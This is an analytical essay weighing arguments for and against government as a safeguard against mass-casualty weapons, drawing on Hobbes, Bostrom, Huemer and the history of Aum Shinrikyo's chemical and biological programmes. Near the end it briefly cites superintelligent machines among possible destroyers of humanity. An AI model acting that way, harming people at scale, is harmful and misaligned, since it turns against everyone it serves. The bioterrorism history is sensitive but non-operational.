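# Is a State Needed to Stop the Release of Mass-Casualty Weapons? The Case For and Against Government as a Safeguard

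## What the question asks

Political philosophers and security analysts disagree about whether people need a state to stop the release of weapons that can kill millions. One side holds that if technology ever puts such a weapon, like an engineered pathogen, within reach of one person or a small group, only a central authority with coercive power can stop the few who would use it. The other side replies that governments have built nearly all weapons of mass destruction and done most of the mass killing, so they are poorly suited to preventing it. The dispute is fairly new in this form because, as the philosopher Michael Huemer notes in *The Case for Tyranny* (2020), until now only governments could kill more than a few thousand people.

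### State, governance and world government

The usual definition of the state comes from Max Weber's *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), which describes it as an organisation that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within some territory. Weber thought one could define the state only by its means, physical force, and not by its ends. Force is not the state's normal or only tool, but everyone else in the territory has a right to use it only as far as the state permits.

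Under this definition, an armed guard at a private laboratory does not break the state's monopoly, since the guard's right to use force comes from the state. A secret murder does not break it either, because the monopoly is over the right to use force, and a state can hold it while knowing little about what people do in private. The definition also does not include a state's aims, so a government that protects its citizens from plague and one that cultivates plague for its army are states in the same sense. The definition therefore leaves open whether states make people safer, which has to be judged on evidence.

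A stateless society would have no monopoly on the use of force, but it could still have police. Market anarchists, who want competing private firms to supply law, policing and defence, expect many people to go on enforcing rules, by force if necessary. They object to one organisation having the final say over who may do so.

Governance is broader than government. In *Governance, Order, and Change in World Politics*, the political scientist James Rosenau (1992) describes both as systems of rule. Police powers back a government's policies, whereas governance rests on shared goals and may have no means of overcoming defiance. The essay *On the Idea of Governance* lists business firms, non-profit organisations and political parties as bodies that govern themselves without sovereign power. DNA manufacturers that agreed among themselves to check their customers would be another example.

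Rosenau adds that a government can function despite widespread opposition, whereas governance fails unless most of the people it affects, or at any rate the strongest among them, accept it. Someone who wants to start a plague will not accept it, so voluntary rules could stop that person only indirectly, through the suppliers, colleagues and laboratories whose help the plan needs. Rosenau also treats governance as effective by definition and speaks of anarchy or chaos where it fails, whereas a weak government is still a government. His definition leaves no room to ask whether governance without a state would prevent an attack, because anything that failed to prevent one would not be governance. It is more useful here to count as governance any rules and enforcement that do without a monopoly on force, whether or not they work.

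The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes world government as the union of all humankind under one common political authority. Alexander Wendt, a theorist of international relations, in effect applies Weber's test to the whole planet, so that a world state would hold a global monopoly on legitimate organised violence. Richard Falk gives a more concrete list of minimum features: compulsory third-party settlement of all disputes under law, disarmament of states and regions, a global legislature with means of enforcement, and some central leadership. Many international arrangements fall short of world government, including treaties and the networks that Anne-Marie Slaughter recommends, in which officials of different countries share information and harmonise their rules without a higher authority to compel them.

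### Which weapons, and where someone could stop them

In 1948 a United Nations commission defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic and radiological weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon of comparable destructive effect (United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons*, 1990). Because this definition lists types of weapons, it can include a poison gas that kills only a dozen people. The dispute about the state instead concerns mass-casualty technology, meaning anything that can kill very large numbers of people in one use or a few. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens are the main examples.

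A mass-casualty weapon need not threaten civilisation as a whole. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines the devastation of civilisation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. A pathogen that killed one per cent of the population would fall far below that threshold but would still kill about eighty million people.

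Nobody can build an atomic bomb without several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either one is hard and costly. The material is a chokepoint because an attacker must have it and others can count, fence and watch it. Nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no non-state actor has ever had one. A pathogen, by contrast, copies itself in its victims, so an attacker needs only a little to start, and the amount released does not determine the amount of harm.

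Bostrom illustrates the difference with two imaginary cases in which five semi-skilled people can make a weapon in a year. If the weapon is one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape. If it is a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release, protection has to stop every plot. Stopping nine of ten plots would save nine cities from nuclear attack but would not prevent the biological catastrophe. Bostrom's agent is hypothetical, and how close real biology comes to it is a separate question.

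Attackers also face different obstacles. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024) draws on a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley to argue that materials were a main barrier to nuclear terrorism, whereas the main barrier to biological weapons has been laboratory skill. Nobody can restrict access to skill the way they can to uranium, and Clancy expects artificial intelligence to make some laboratory skills easier to acquire.

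A safeguard can act when a weapon is invented, acquired or released, or while it spreads. Scientists can decline to do or publish research that would show how to make the weapon. Suppliers can refuse to sell materials, machines or services to customers who might misuse them. Bostrom suggests, for instance, that a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs a synthesis machine. Someone can find the attackers before they act, which is preventive policing. There is also still time to act after the release of a pathogen, though hardly after that of a bomb. An epidemic usually takes weeks or months to reach most of its victims, and vaccines, protective equipment, clean air and quarantine can slow or end it.

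These safeguards depend on force to different degrees. A supplier can refuse an order without help from the police, and vaccines and filters work against a germ whatever the attacker intended. Searching a house or detaining someone who has not yet hurt anybody requires coercion, and the case for a state is probably strongest there.

### Four claims that people run together

Someone who says that society needs a state to prevent such attacks may mean any of these:

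- Some state is necessary: without one, somebody will sooner or later carry out a catastrophic release.
- A state is sufficient: where there is one, no such release will happen.
- A state stronger than today's is necessary, with far more power to watch people and intervene early.
- A world authority is necessary, because separate states cannot do the job between them.

Evidence against one of these claims often does not count against the others. The history of government weapons programmes, for example, is strong evidence against the claim that a state is sufficient, since a state that builds a weapon may use it, lose it or teach others how to make it. But that history does not by itself show that people could manage without a state. When a reader of Huemer's essay objected that the state had historically been the best means for a small group to ruin whole peoples, Huemer replied that this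 was certainly true but did not help against "crazy individuals". To refute the claim that a state is necessary, the objector must also show that states add more danger than they remove, or that something else could remove it as well as they do.

"Necessary" also has a strict and a loose reading. On the strict reading, no stateless arrangement could prevent a catastrophe. That claim would be very hard to prove, and a single workable design would refute it. On the loose reading, the risk is lower with a state than with any available alternative. Only the loose reading is worth arguing about, and whether it is true can depend on the level of technology.

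Whether today's states are strong enough is a separate question from whether the world needs a single authority. Bostrom treats weak preventive policing within each territory and weak governance among states as distinct features of the present order. Every government could tighten its own policing without an authority above it, and a world authority could take charge of armaments while leaving domestic policing as it is. Albert Einstein's 1946 proposal, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was roughly of the second kind. It called for a world government that would settle conflicts between nations by judicial decision and have sole control of offensive weapons.

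The case for stronger states can lead to a case for a world authority when everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant, which is called a weakest-link problem. If a pathogen from the worst-policed territory can reach everyone, strong policing in all the other countries protects nobody for long. This argument holds only if the pathogen can cross every border and no defence can contain it.

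### Hobbes and von Neumann

The idea that ordinary people's power to kill is a reason to have a state goes back at least to Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes argues that people are equal enough that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger, so strength alone keeps nobody safe. Two people who want the same thing become enemies, and each has reason to strike first. Because some people enjoy conquest, even people with modest aims must extend their power to survive. Hobbes calls this condition war, by which he means a standing readiness to fight. He argues that people can escape it only under a common power that keeps them all in awe.

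Mass-casualty technology strengthens this argument's premise that people are equal but weakens its conclusion that a common power can keep them safe. If the weakest person can kill a million others, people are more equal in Hobbes's sense than they were in 1651. But the common power works through fear. Hobbes lists fear of death first among the passions that incline people to peace, and an attacker who is ready to die has too little of it. Threats of punishment don't deter such a person, so the sovereign has to find the plot in time, and nothing in Hobbes's reasoning guarantees that. Hobbes also didn't think that a state makes precautions unnecessary. As part of his evidence that people distrust each other, he points out that they lock their doors and chests even though they know there are laws and armed officers.

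Hobbes did not extend his argument for government to a world state. He observed that kings stand in the "posture of gladiators", with guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours, but that they protect their subjects' industry by doing so, which spares them the misery of people without any government. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is the first statement of the view that a world state is unnecessary. The reasoning depends on how much harm states can do to one another's subjects. Daniel Deudney, and Wendt after him, argued that nuclear weapons had left states as vulnerable to one another as individuals are in Hobbes's state of nature. Wendt thinks a world state is inevitable, while Deudney has come to favour mutual restraints among states with no hierarchy over them.

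The mathematician John von Neumann had already described the geographical side of the problem in *Can We Survive Technology?*, where he argued that the world had become "undersized and underorganized". He had contributed to the American nuclear weapons programme and sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission when *Fortune* magazine published the essay in June 1955. In his view, the industrial revolution had had a margin of safety since the eighteenth century because there was always more territory to expand into and a larger political unit to absorb the strain. Human reaction times hardly change, so faster machines and communications mainly let people do larger things in the same time, rather than the same things in less time. Each advance therefore enlarged the area that an operation affected, but that area could not grow beyond the size of the earth. Weapons and, in time, control of the climate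 would let people at one point on the globe affect any other, while political authority still stopped at the border.

Von Neumann did not think that banning the dangerous techniques would solve the problem. Useful and harmful techniques are so closely related that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". Military secrecy tries to separate them and succeeds for perhaps five years, but a ban would have to last much longer. Somebody would also have to enforce it worldwide, because the forbidden techniques have military value and are close to useful ones, so cheats would gain an advantage. Von Neumann thought that an authority able to enforce it would have to be so extensive and so perfect that it could exist only if the world had already resolved its international problems. He would have preferred to abolish war, but doubted that practical reasons alone would bring that about. He ended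 with "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" and a call for new political forms that he did not describe.

Von Neumann's essay has proved more accurate about the structure of the problem than about its timing. He thought that within a few decades energy might be free and people would probably be intervening in the climate on a scale hard to imagine, but neither happened. He thought secrecy could achieve a delay of several years, which would be too short to resolve the crisis. Clancy also suggests that such a delay could be quite valuable if artificial intelligence is about to transform society, and perhaps the means of defence with it.

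Nearly all the actors in the essay are states: two superpowers, other countries about to acquire their own arsenals, and governments that might one day use the weather as a weapon. Writers who now argue that a state is necessary imagine an individual, the secret killer Hobbes described, armed with a weapon that has the reach that worried von Neumann.

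## The argument that a state is necessary

The modern case for the state as a guard against such attacks rests mainly on Bostrom's paper and Huemer's essay. Neither author numbers his steps, but between them they supply this argument:

1. Technology grows more powerful and cheaper, and people can turn almost any of it to harm.
2. Among billions of people, some would use it to kill everyone if they could.
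3. The prospect of punishment or a lawsuit does not deter those people.
4. Somebody must therefore stop them before they act.
5. Only a central authority with coercive power can do that reliably.

Huemer is an unlikely source for this argument because he is an anarchist. His book *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013) made him well known among libertarians. In *An Introduction to the Problem of Authority* (2025), he summarizes its thesis as the claim that no state has genuine authority, meaning a right to command and coerce that private people lack. He begins his essay on tyranny by admitting that until recently he knew of no very strong argument against libertarianism. His argument relies on neither trust in governments nor a duty to obey them, so an anarchist cannot escape it by rejecting those. A state might have no right to anyone's obedience and still be the only thing that prevents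 a plague. In a later interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Michael Huemer*, he called this the strongest argument for keeping the state.

The state he has in mind is "pretty intrusive", but he sees no interesting argument for concentration camps or for a ban on criticising the government. His argument starts from the value of the future. If humanity lasts another million years, with eight billion people alive at any time and each living eighty years, about 100 trillion people will be born. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction this century is then an expected loss of 100 million lives. Readers who give little weight to future people can skip this step, since an attack that killed most people now alive would be bad enough.

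### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because nobody can un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball by luck rather than careful policy.

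To show what such a technology might look like, Bostrom imagines a different history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but a bomb turned out to need material that is very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In this "easy nukes" scenario, Szilard cannot keep the secret for long. Few of his colleagues will stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the idea. Even if he persuades the American government to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, some of the physicists who lose their jobs will work out what the danger is, and scientists abroad will discover it independently.

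The government can then try to get rid of the ingredients, but one of them, glass, is everywhere. Extortionists, nihilists and people who want to see what happens destroy many cities. The authorities respond with paid informers, frequent raids on homes and perhaps execution on the spot for possessing banned materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, order collapses and factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody has the means to build a bomb.

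The story is a reminder that bombs are hard to make because of physics, not because anyone arranged it that way. It is not evidence that a black ball exists. It also gives reason to doubt that an ordinary state would be enough, because the government in the story gains almost unlimited power and still loses many cities.

From the urn Bostrom derives the vulnerable world hypothesis. If technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

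- States cannot watch people and intervene reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law.
- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, particularly where vital national interests are at stake.
- People and states have the usual wide range of motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

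"Semi-anarchic" here describes the present world, with all its governments. Bostrom points out in a note that even well-run states fail to prevent every murder, which he counts as a degree of anarchy "at the bottom". So if the hypothesis is true, states like today's are not enough, but it does not compare a world that has states with one that has none.

Bostrom calls the danger from individuals a Type-1 vulnerability, which exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The easier an attack is, the less destructive it has to be to qualify. Easy nukes qualify even though one bomber could hardly ruin civilisation, because hundreds of people acting separately would each destroy a city. Bostrom's five-person germ plot, which he calls "moderately easy bio-doom", also qualifies, and he expects civilisation would probably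 fall within a few years.

### The arithmetic of many possible attackers

Suppose N people can carry out a catastrophic attack, each has the same chance p of succeeding in any given year, and they act independently. The chance that nobody succeeds in t years is then (1 − p) raised to the power N × t. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician John Sotos (2017) used this model to estimate how long technological civilisations last, and found a median lifespan of about 0.7 divided by N × p years.

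The table sets p at one in a million. It is an illustration and not a forecast, since nobody knows the true figure.

| People able to attack | Risk in one year | Risk over 50 years | Share of otherwise successful attacks to stop for a yearly risk of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 5% | none |
| 10,000 | 1% | 39% | 90% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 99% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | almost 100% | 99.9% |

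With a million able people, a police force that stopped 99 attacks out of 100 would still leave a risk of about 1 per cent a year. Even the target of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to about 5 per cent over fifty years. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) used the same one-in-a-million chance and found a median survival time of 231 years with 3,000 able people, 23 years with 30,000 and less than four years with 180,000. Sotos thought one in a million was probably too low an estimate for people with the know-how.

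The model stops at the first success and leaves out near misses, although a failed attack would surely change how people guard against the next one. It also assumes that attackers act independently, when one attack may inspire others. It accounts for defences only indirectly, through N. If a vaccine means that someone's weapon can no longer end civilisation, Sotos no longer counts that person in N.

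The meaning of "one in a million" also makes a large difference. In the table it is a yearly chance that applies to everybody. Bostrom uses it as a share of people, and finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. Suppose that one in a million does, that these people never change, and that they succeed as soon as they are able. A group of 10,000 able people then has a 1 per cent chance of including one. If it doesn't, the group stays harmless until new members join. If the whole group were replaced twice in fifty years, it would have included 30,000 people, and the total risk would be about 3 per cent instead of 39. With a million able people, the chance that the group includes an attacker is 63 per cent from the start, so the distinction hardly matters. The argument is therefore strong if the technology reaches millions of people, but much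 more sensitive to guesses about psychology if it reaches only thousands.

Bostrom thinks that reducing the number of willing attackers, instead of policing everyone, would achieve little. He suggests that halving this group, which he calls the apocalyptic residual, might cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive a new black ball would be. It might let one person kill a million people, a hundred million, or everyone, and Bostrom treats these as roughly equally likely. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could therefore be one, dozens, or more than a thousand. Halving the residual saves civilisation only if that number lies between the residual's old and new sizes. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of one order of magnitude (a factor of ten). If the plausible numbers spread evenly over three orders of magnitude,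 halving removes about 10 per cent of the risk, and if they spread over six, about 5 per cent.

This estimate assumes that devastation is almost certain whenever the residual is large enough. In the table's model, attackers often fail or never try, so halving their number can help much more. With 10,000 able people, halving the number of attackers cuts the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.5 and the fifty-year risk from 39 per cent to 22. With a million, it mostly delays a catastrophe, raising the median wait from about eight months to about seventeen. So Bostrom's pessimism about changing people's motives seems right for a weapon that anyone can make but too strong for one that only specialists can make. He partly allows for this, since he thinks closer screening of laboratory staff could make a real difference in the first years after such a discovery.

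### Whether killing is getting easier

The premise about technology comes mainly from Huemer, who argues that technologies become more potent, so that one user can produce larger effects, and more efficient, so that those effects take less money, time and skill. They also remain "pervertable", meaning that whatever can do something great can usually do something horrible too. Jet aircraft let people cross long distances quickly and cheaply, but they also made the attacks of September 2001 possible. Huemer concludes that if this continues for long enough, a single person will be able to destroy everything cheaply and easily.

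The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is sceptical of a common warning in the technology world that guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes and hacking let ever smaller groups do more damage. He had yet to see anyone show a data series with such a trend for any of them. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of the lethality of weapons. The index rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need big support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. One of Hanson's readers objected that a thief does not pay what a weapon cost to build. That is a fair criticism of measuring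 lethality per dollar, but it does not provide the data series Hanson was looking for.

Hanson's doubt is a serious problem for Huemer, who infers the future from a trend. If technology had been steadily empowering small attackers in the way it has empowered airlines and armies, the record ought to show it by now. The hijackers of 2001 were a team with an organisation behind them, so they are a weak counterexample to Kelly. (These remarks are from 2018 or earlier, and a trend could have begun since.)

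Bostrom's argument suffers less, because a single discovery could produce a black ball without any earlier trend. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the American armed forces at the end of the Second World War, who said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy. But the bomb relied on physics that hardly anyone had suspected a few decades before, and experience with ordinary explosives could not show whether it would work.

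But if we can learn little about black balls from the past, Bostrom cannot use it to show that one is likely either. Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even under today's weak governance. He treats the two as ends of a continuum and thinks it is worth asking where our world lies on it, although nobody knows. That seems to me a roughly correct reading of the evidence.

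One of Huemer's readers argued that no technology goes from a minor threat to an existential one overnight. Attackers would first manage something smaller, like wrecking the internet or the financial markets, and people could abandon anarchism then. Huemer did not reply, but Bostrom has a partial answer. A laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger might explain how to misuse it the next, but a system for watching and stopping attackers takes years to build. This is a good reason not to count on a warning, though it does not show that discoveries usually arrive so abruptly.

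The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to the urn metaphor because it makes invention look random. New technologies grow out of related ones, so he proposes mapping the possible technologies in advance, identifying the catastrophic ones and leaving them undeveloped. If that worked, people could restrict a few lines of research instead of watching everyone. Huemer doubts that anyone can foresee all the ways of destroying the species. Attackers could also use a good map to find dangerous technologies.

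### The willing few

Huemer's second premise requires only that people differ, not a dark view of human nature. If everyone alive could destroy the species and one person in a billion wanted to, there would be eight such people. This is why he believes "with near-100% probability" that humanity would be gone within a year of an invention that gave everyone this power. The premise is very safe when everyone is able to attack, but if only 10,000 specialists are able, the same rate implies about a 1 in 100,000 chance that any of them is willing.

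Several of Huemer's readers suggested better moral education, or even changing people genetically. He replied that people still commit suicide and murder, even though evolution has shaped them to survive and culture teaches them not to kill. Upbringing can make such acts rare, but not rare enough if eight billion people can each destroy everyone.

Ćirković complains that Bostrom says little about who belongs to the apocalyptic residual and warns against treating it as a fixed list of people. He thinks totalitarianism creates a significant part of it. His example is Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is not evidence of how often this happens. But if repression does turn some people into willing attackers, a state that watches everyone increases the number of plots it has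 to stop. The argument so far does not account for this increase.

Punishment does not deter the apocalyptic residual, almost by definition. Bostrom concludes that deterrence would be inadequate even if every attacker were certain to get caught. But his list of possible attackers also includes extortionists, who presumably want to survive and keep the money, so the threat of punishment might deter some of them. Such threats work less well when attackers are hard to identify. The legal scholar Benjamin Wittes (2010), in *Innovation's Darker Future*, notes that investigators took seven years to attribute the American anthrax letters of 2001, and that doubts remained even then.

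Liability might also influence people other than the attacker. A reader of Huemer's essay proposed making producers and sellers liable for what customers do with their products. If gun makers had to pay for every wrongful death, he argued, they would create the best system of background checks ever seen. Huemer did not answer. The proposal is compatible with his claim that lawsuits don't frighten a suicidal attacker, because it relies on deterring the supplier, who has a business to lose.

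If threats fail, someone has to prevent the attack or make it survivable. In the online discussion of the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, its author argued that mass surveillance is unnecessary even if a deadly engineered pathogen exists, because very good vaccines or protective equipment would also be enough. A commenter replied that this does not contradict Bostrom, because a Type-1 vulnerability by definition devastates civilisation by default, so assuming one means assuming that protective equipment won't save us. The commenter is right about the definition, but it makes Bostrom's conclusion easier to reach and less informative. People still need to know whether any real technology will meet the definition once they have built the defences they could build.

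Huemer argues here from cost rather than from a definition. He says defence generally loses to attack because destroying things is cheaper than protecting them. He recounts that when the Soviet Union considered a missile defence system, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara answered that the United States would build more missiles, which cost less than the means to shoot them down. This is a single example about missiles, and the ratio of costs may be quite different for germs.

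### From prevention to a central authority

Both authors offer the least argument for the claim that prevention requires a central authority. Bostrom writes that states would need to monitor their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing mass destruction. He discusses how much policing this would take, but not whether anyone other than a state could do it.

Huemer gives the step one short paragraph. After criticising targeted restrictions and defensive technology, he suggests that everyone may need close monitoring at all times, so that "other people can immediately intervene" when someone tries to destroy the world. He adds that this applies especially to government officials, and asks his readers for a better alternative. Nothing in the paragraph requires a monopoly on force. The "other people" could be neighbours, employers or a security firm. One reader proposed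 that private digital companies do the watching, which Huemer also left unanswered.

Huemer's replies to other readers come closer to an argument for the state. One reader had written that markets would handle the risk well unless safety is a public good, something that benefits people whether or not they pay for it. Huemer answered that it is one, since whoever stops the destruction of the world does everybody else a huge favour. This is a good reason to expect private firms to provide too little prevention. But the reader had also pointed out that governments fail in their own ways when they supply public goods, and that nobody can assume in advance that they will do better. Huemer did not show that they would.

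Another reader thought that states are far more dangerous than individuals. Huemer replied that if only the largest governments had a doomsday technology, the species would last longer by many orders of magnitude than if everyone had it. Almost everyone wants to survive, so a decision by any large group is fairly safe unless the group is selected for craziness. The comparison is convincing for decisions made by large groups, but governments do not always decide that way. Huemer complains in the same essay that the American president may legally launch a nuclear first strike at any time and for any reason. He also said he did not think the question was whether there should be a government, because one already exists and is unlikely to go away soon. That is sensible for practical purposes, but it means his essay is about what an existing state should do, and he does not argue in it that people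 need one.

A better argument for the last step is that would-be attackers will not accept voluntary rules, so somebody must be able to search and detain them without their consent. That power must reach nearly everybody. Suppose a million people are able to carry out an attack, and each has the one-in-a-million yearly chance of doing so. If security firms stop every attack by their customers but 1 per cent of the million have no firm watching them, those 10,000 people still pose a risk of 1 per cent a year. Competing firms may well leave gaps of that size, and a single authority with jurisdiction over everyone would leave fewer.

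Because of the weakest-link problem, the same reasoning counts against separate states. If gaps in coverage rule out private firms, they also rule out the present system of states, and the argument leads to a world authority or very close cooperation between governments. Bostrom accepts this, and thinks it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack the means of preventing such an attack. Anyone who thinks two hundred governments could close the gaps by agreement needs to explain why private organisations could not. There may be a good answer (governments can tax, and they already have police and borders), but neither Bostrom nor Huemer gives it.

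Wittes accepts most of these premises but reaches a different conclusion. He thinks that technology is spreading destructive power to individuals and that traditional deterrence is increasingly ill-suited to the threat. Yet he predicts "a significant erosion of the federal government's monopoly over security policy", with responsibility passing to thousands of companies and universities because they do most of the relevant research, including the research behind the defences. He still expects the state to have a role, probably one that involves a lot of intrusive surveillance, so he is not describing a stateless society. But his prediction implies that prevention can be necessary without one body having to do all of it.

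Huemer's argument also seems to conflict with his own book. A reader pointed out that in the book he predicts that armies would shrink away under anarchy because defence is cheaper than attack, whereas in the essay he says that attack is cheaper than defence. Huemer did not respond. Both claims can be true, because conquering a country and ruling its people is much harder than killing them. But if they are, his argument that anarchists need not fear invasion does not apply to a person who only wants to destroy.

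Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. If it is true, he argues, a general ability to survive whatever technologies are invented would require both extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. He allows that narrower measures, such as background checks in laboratories, could deal with particular threats. He concludes that there is a "pro tanto reason" to strengthen policing and governance, meaning a reason that other considerations may outweigh. Its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not say whether strengthening them would be desirable overall.

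Bostrom also says he will discuss almost none of the downsides of his remedies, partly because they are well known. Hanson objects that an author who looks for new and extreme scenarios in which more governance would save us should look just as hard for ones in which it would ruin us. He cites the lawyers' saying that "bad cases make bad law" and doubts that anyone can weigh such unlikely extremes against each other. Bostrom concedes in a note that his remedies could in theory make civilisation more vulnerable, for example if leaders with greater powers of surveillance were more prone to foolish decisions.

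## How many people could and would do it

The quantitative case for a state depends on how many people could carry out a catastrophic attack and how likely each of them is to try. Nobody has measured either. The closest thing to data is the history of the few private groups that have tried.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is probably the best real example of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, and it was rich. Shoko Asahara, an acupuncturist, started it as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, it had about 4,000 members by 1989. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties there, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Much of this account comes from interviews with senior members, some of them on death row, that Danzig, Sageman and Leighton used for their 2011 report *Aum Shinrikyo*.

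Asahara first predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could avert. Later he taught that only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary elections, in which the sect spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. Its members had already begun killing people. In 1989 they murdered a follower who wanted to leave and, some months later, a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the attacks themselves, and each crime made it harder for them to back out.

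The head of the biological work had a degree in veterinary medicine and had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. In 1990 the group brewed huge volumes of a liquid it believed was poisonous and spread it from trucks around parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two American naval bases, but nobody fell ill. One member reportedly slipped into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but showed no other ill effects. From 1992 the sect worked on a different agent, which may have killed some birds and pets but apparently harmed no people. Most likely it never obtained a strain that could hurt anyone, and Bleek thinks it would probably have failed at the later steps anyway. Asahara decided that Americans exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

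Aum had more success with chemical weapons. In June 1994 it released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people and injuring hundreds. On 20 March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016) puts the toll of that attack at thirteen dead and more than 5,500 injured. After five years of work and millions of dollars in spending, Aum killed about twenty people in the two attacks, far fewer than the 168 people two men killed with a truck bomb in Oklahoma City in April 1995.

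The police had several chances to stop Aum. In autumn 1990 they arrested three of its leaders for fraud in a land purchase, without knowing that the sect was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. Aum expected a raid to follow, so it dismantled its weapons facilities, and it did not revive the biological work until 1992. In 1993 neighbours of one of its buildings complained of a foul smell and a slime that rained down around them. Police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. After the Matsumoto attack, investigators suspected a local man whose wife was in a coma from the gas.

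Part of the explanation is legal. Aum had been a registered religious body since 1989, which made officials wary of appearing to persecute it, and no Japanese law prohibited making sarin. Different prefectural police forces were also investigating separate crimes. Police found traces of sarin production near the sect's main compound late in 1994 and planned a large raid for 22 March 1995. Aum learned that a raid was coming and attacked the subway on 20 March.

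This refutes the claim that a state is sufficient, since Japan had an effective monopoly on force and years of warning. But it doesn't show that only mass surveillance would have worked. The police could have tested the samples they already had, and a law against making nerve agents would have let them search much earlier. People who plan mass murder often commit other crimes first, which is how the arrests of 1990 accidentally delayed the programme. Bleek similarly concludes that a firm response to a group's early crimes may prevent worse ones later.

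### Two smaller programmes

In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh living on a commune in Oregon planned to win a county election by making other voters too ill to vote. As a trial run, they contaminated food in ten restaurants. This made 751 people ill, 45 of whom needed hospital treatment, but killed nobody. The authorities at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant staff. They established that it was an attack only about a year later, after the guru had accused his own lieutenants. The attackers needed little skill, but they weren't trying to kill anyone.

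Al-Qaeda began a biological programme in 1999, recruited two people with scientific training and set up a laboratory near Kandahar in Afghanistan. The American-led invasion ended the work after about two years, and as far as anyone knows the programme had killed no one. Bleek counts Aum Shinrikyo's programme and the anthrax letters of 2001 as the only known non-state efforts to make and spread airborne biological weapons.

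### Who would want to

In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) imagines a world in which every citizen has a doomsday button and asks who would press it. Anyone who wants human extinction must be willing to die and also want everyone else dead. This rules out most states and political terrorists. Al-Qaeda, for example, wants to change humanity rather than end it, and suicide bombers die so that their group can survive.

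Torres's five categories of possible destroyers include superintelligent machines, ecoterrorists and "idiosyncratic actors", who have private motives such as revenge. Torres suspects that this last group is the largest. The two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 killed thirteen people, but the propane bombs they planted could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria if they had exploded. Torres thinks it plausible that the two would have pressed a button that killed everyone. That is speculation, since someone who wants to kill his classmates may not want to kill everyone else. But the failed bombs show that attackers may want to kill many more people than they manage to.

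Wanting extinction is too strict a test for the dispute about the state. Asahara expected his followers to survive. RISE, a small American group of the early 1970s, also expected its members to survive. It wanted to kill off the rest of humanity and repopulate the earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. A safeguard has to stop people like these as well, and they presumably outnumber people who want everyone dead, including themselves.

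Torres also expects that far more people could cause such a disaster by mistake than would cause one on purpose. If so, part of the danger comes from people who mean no harm, and searching for plots will not find them.

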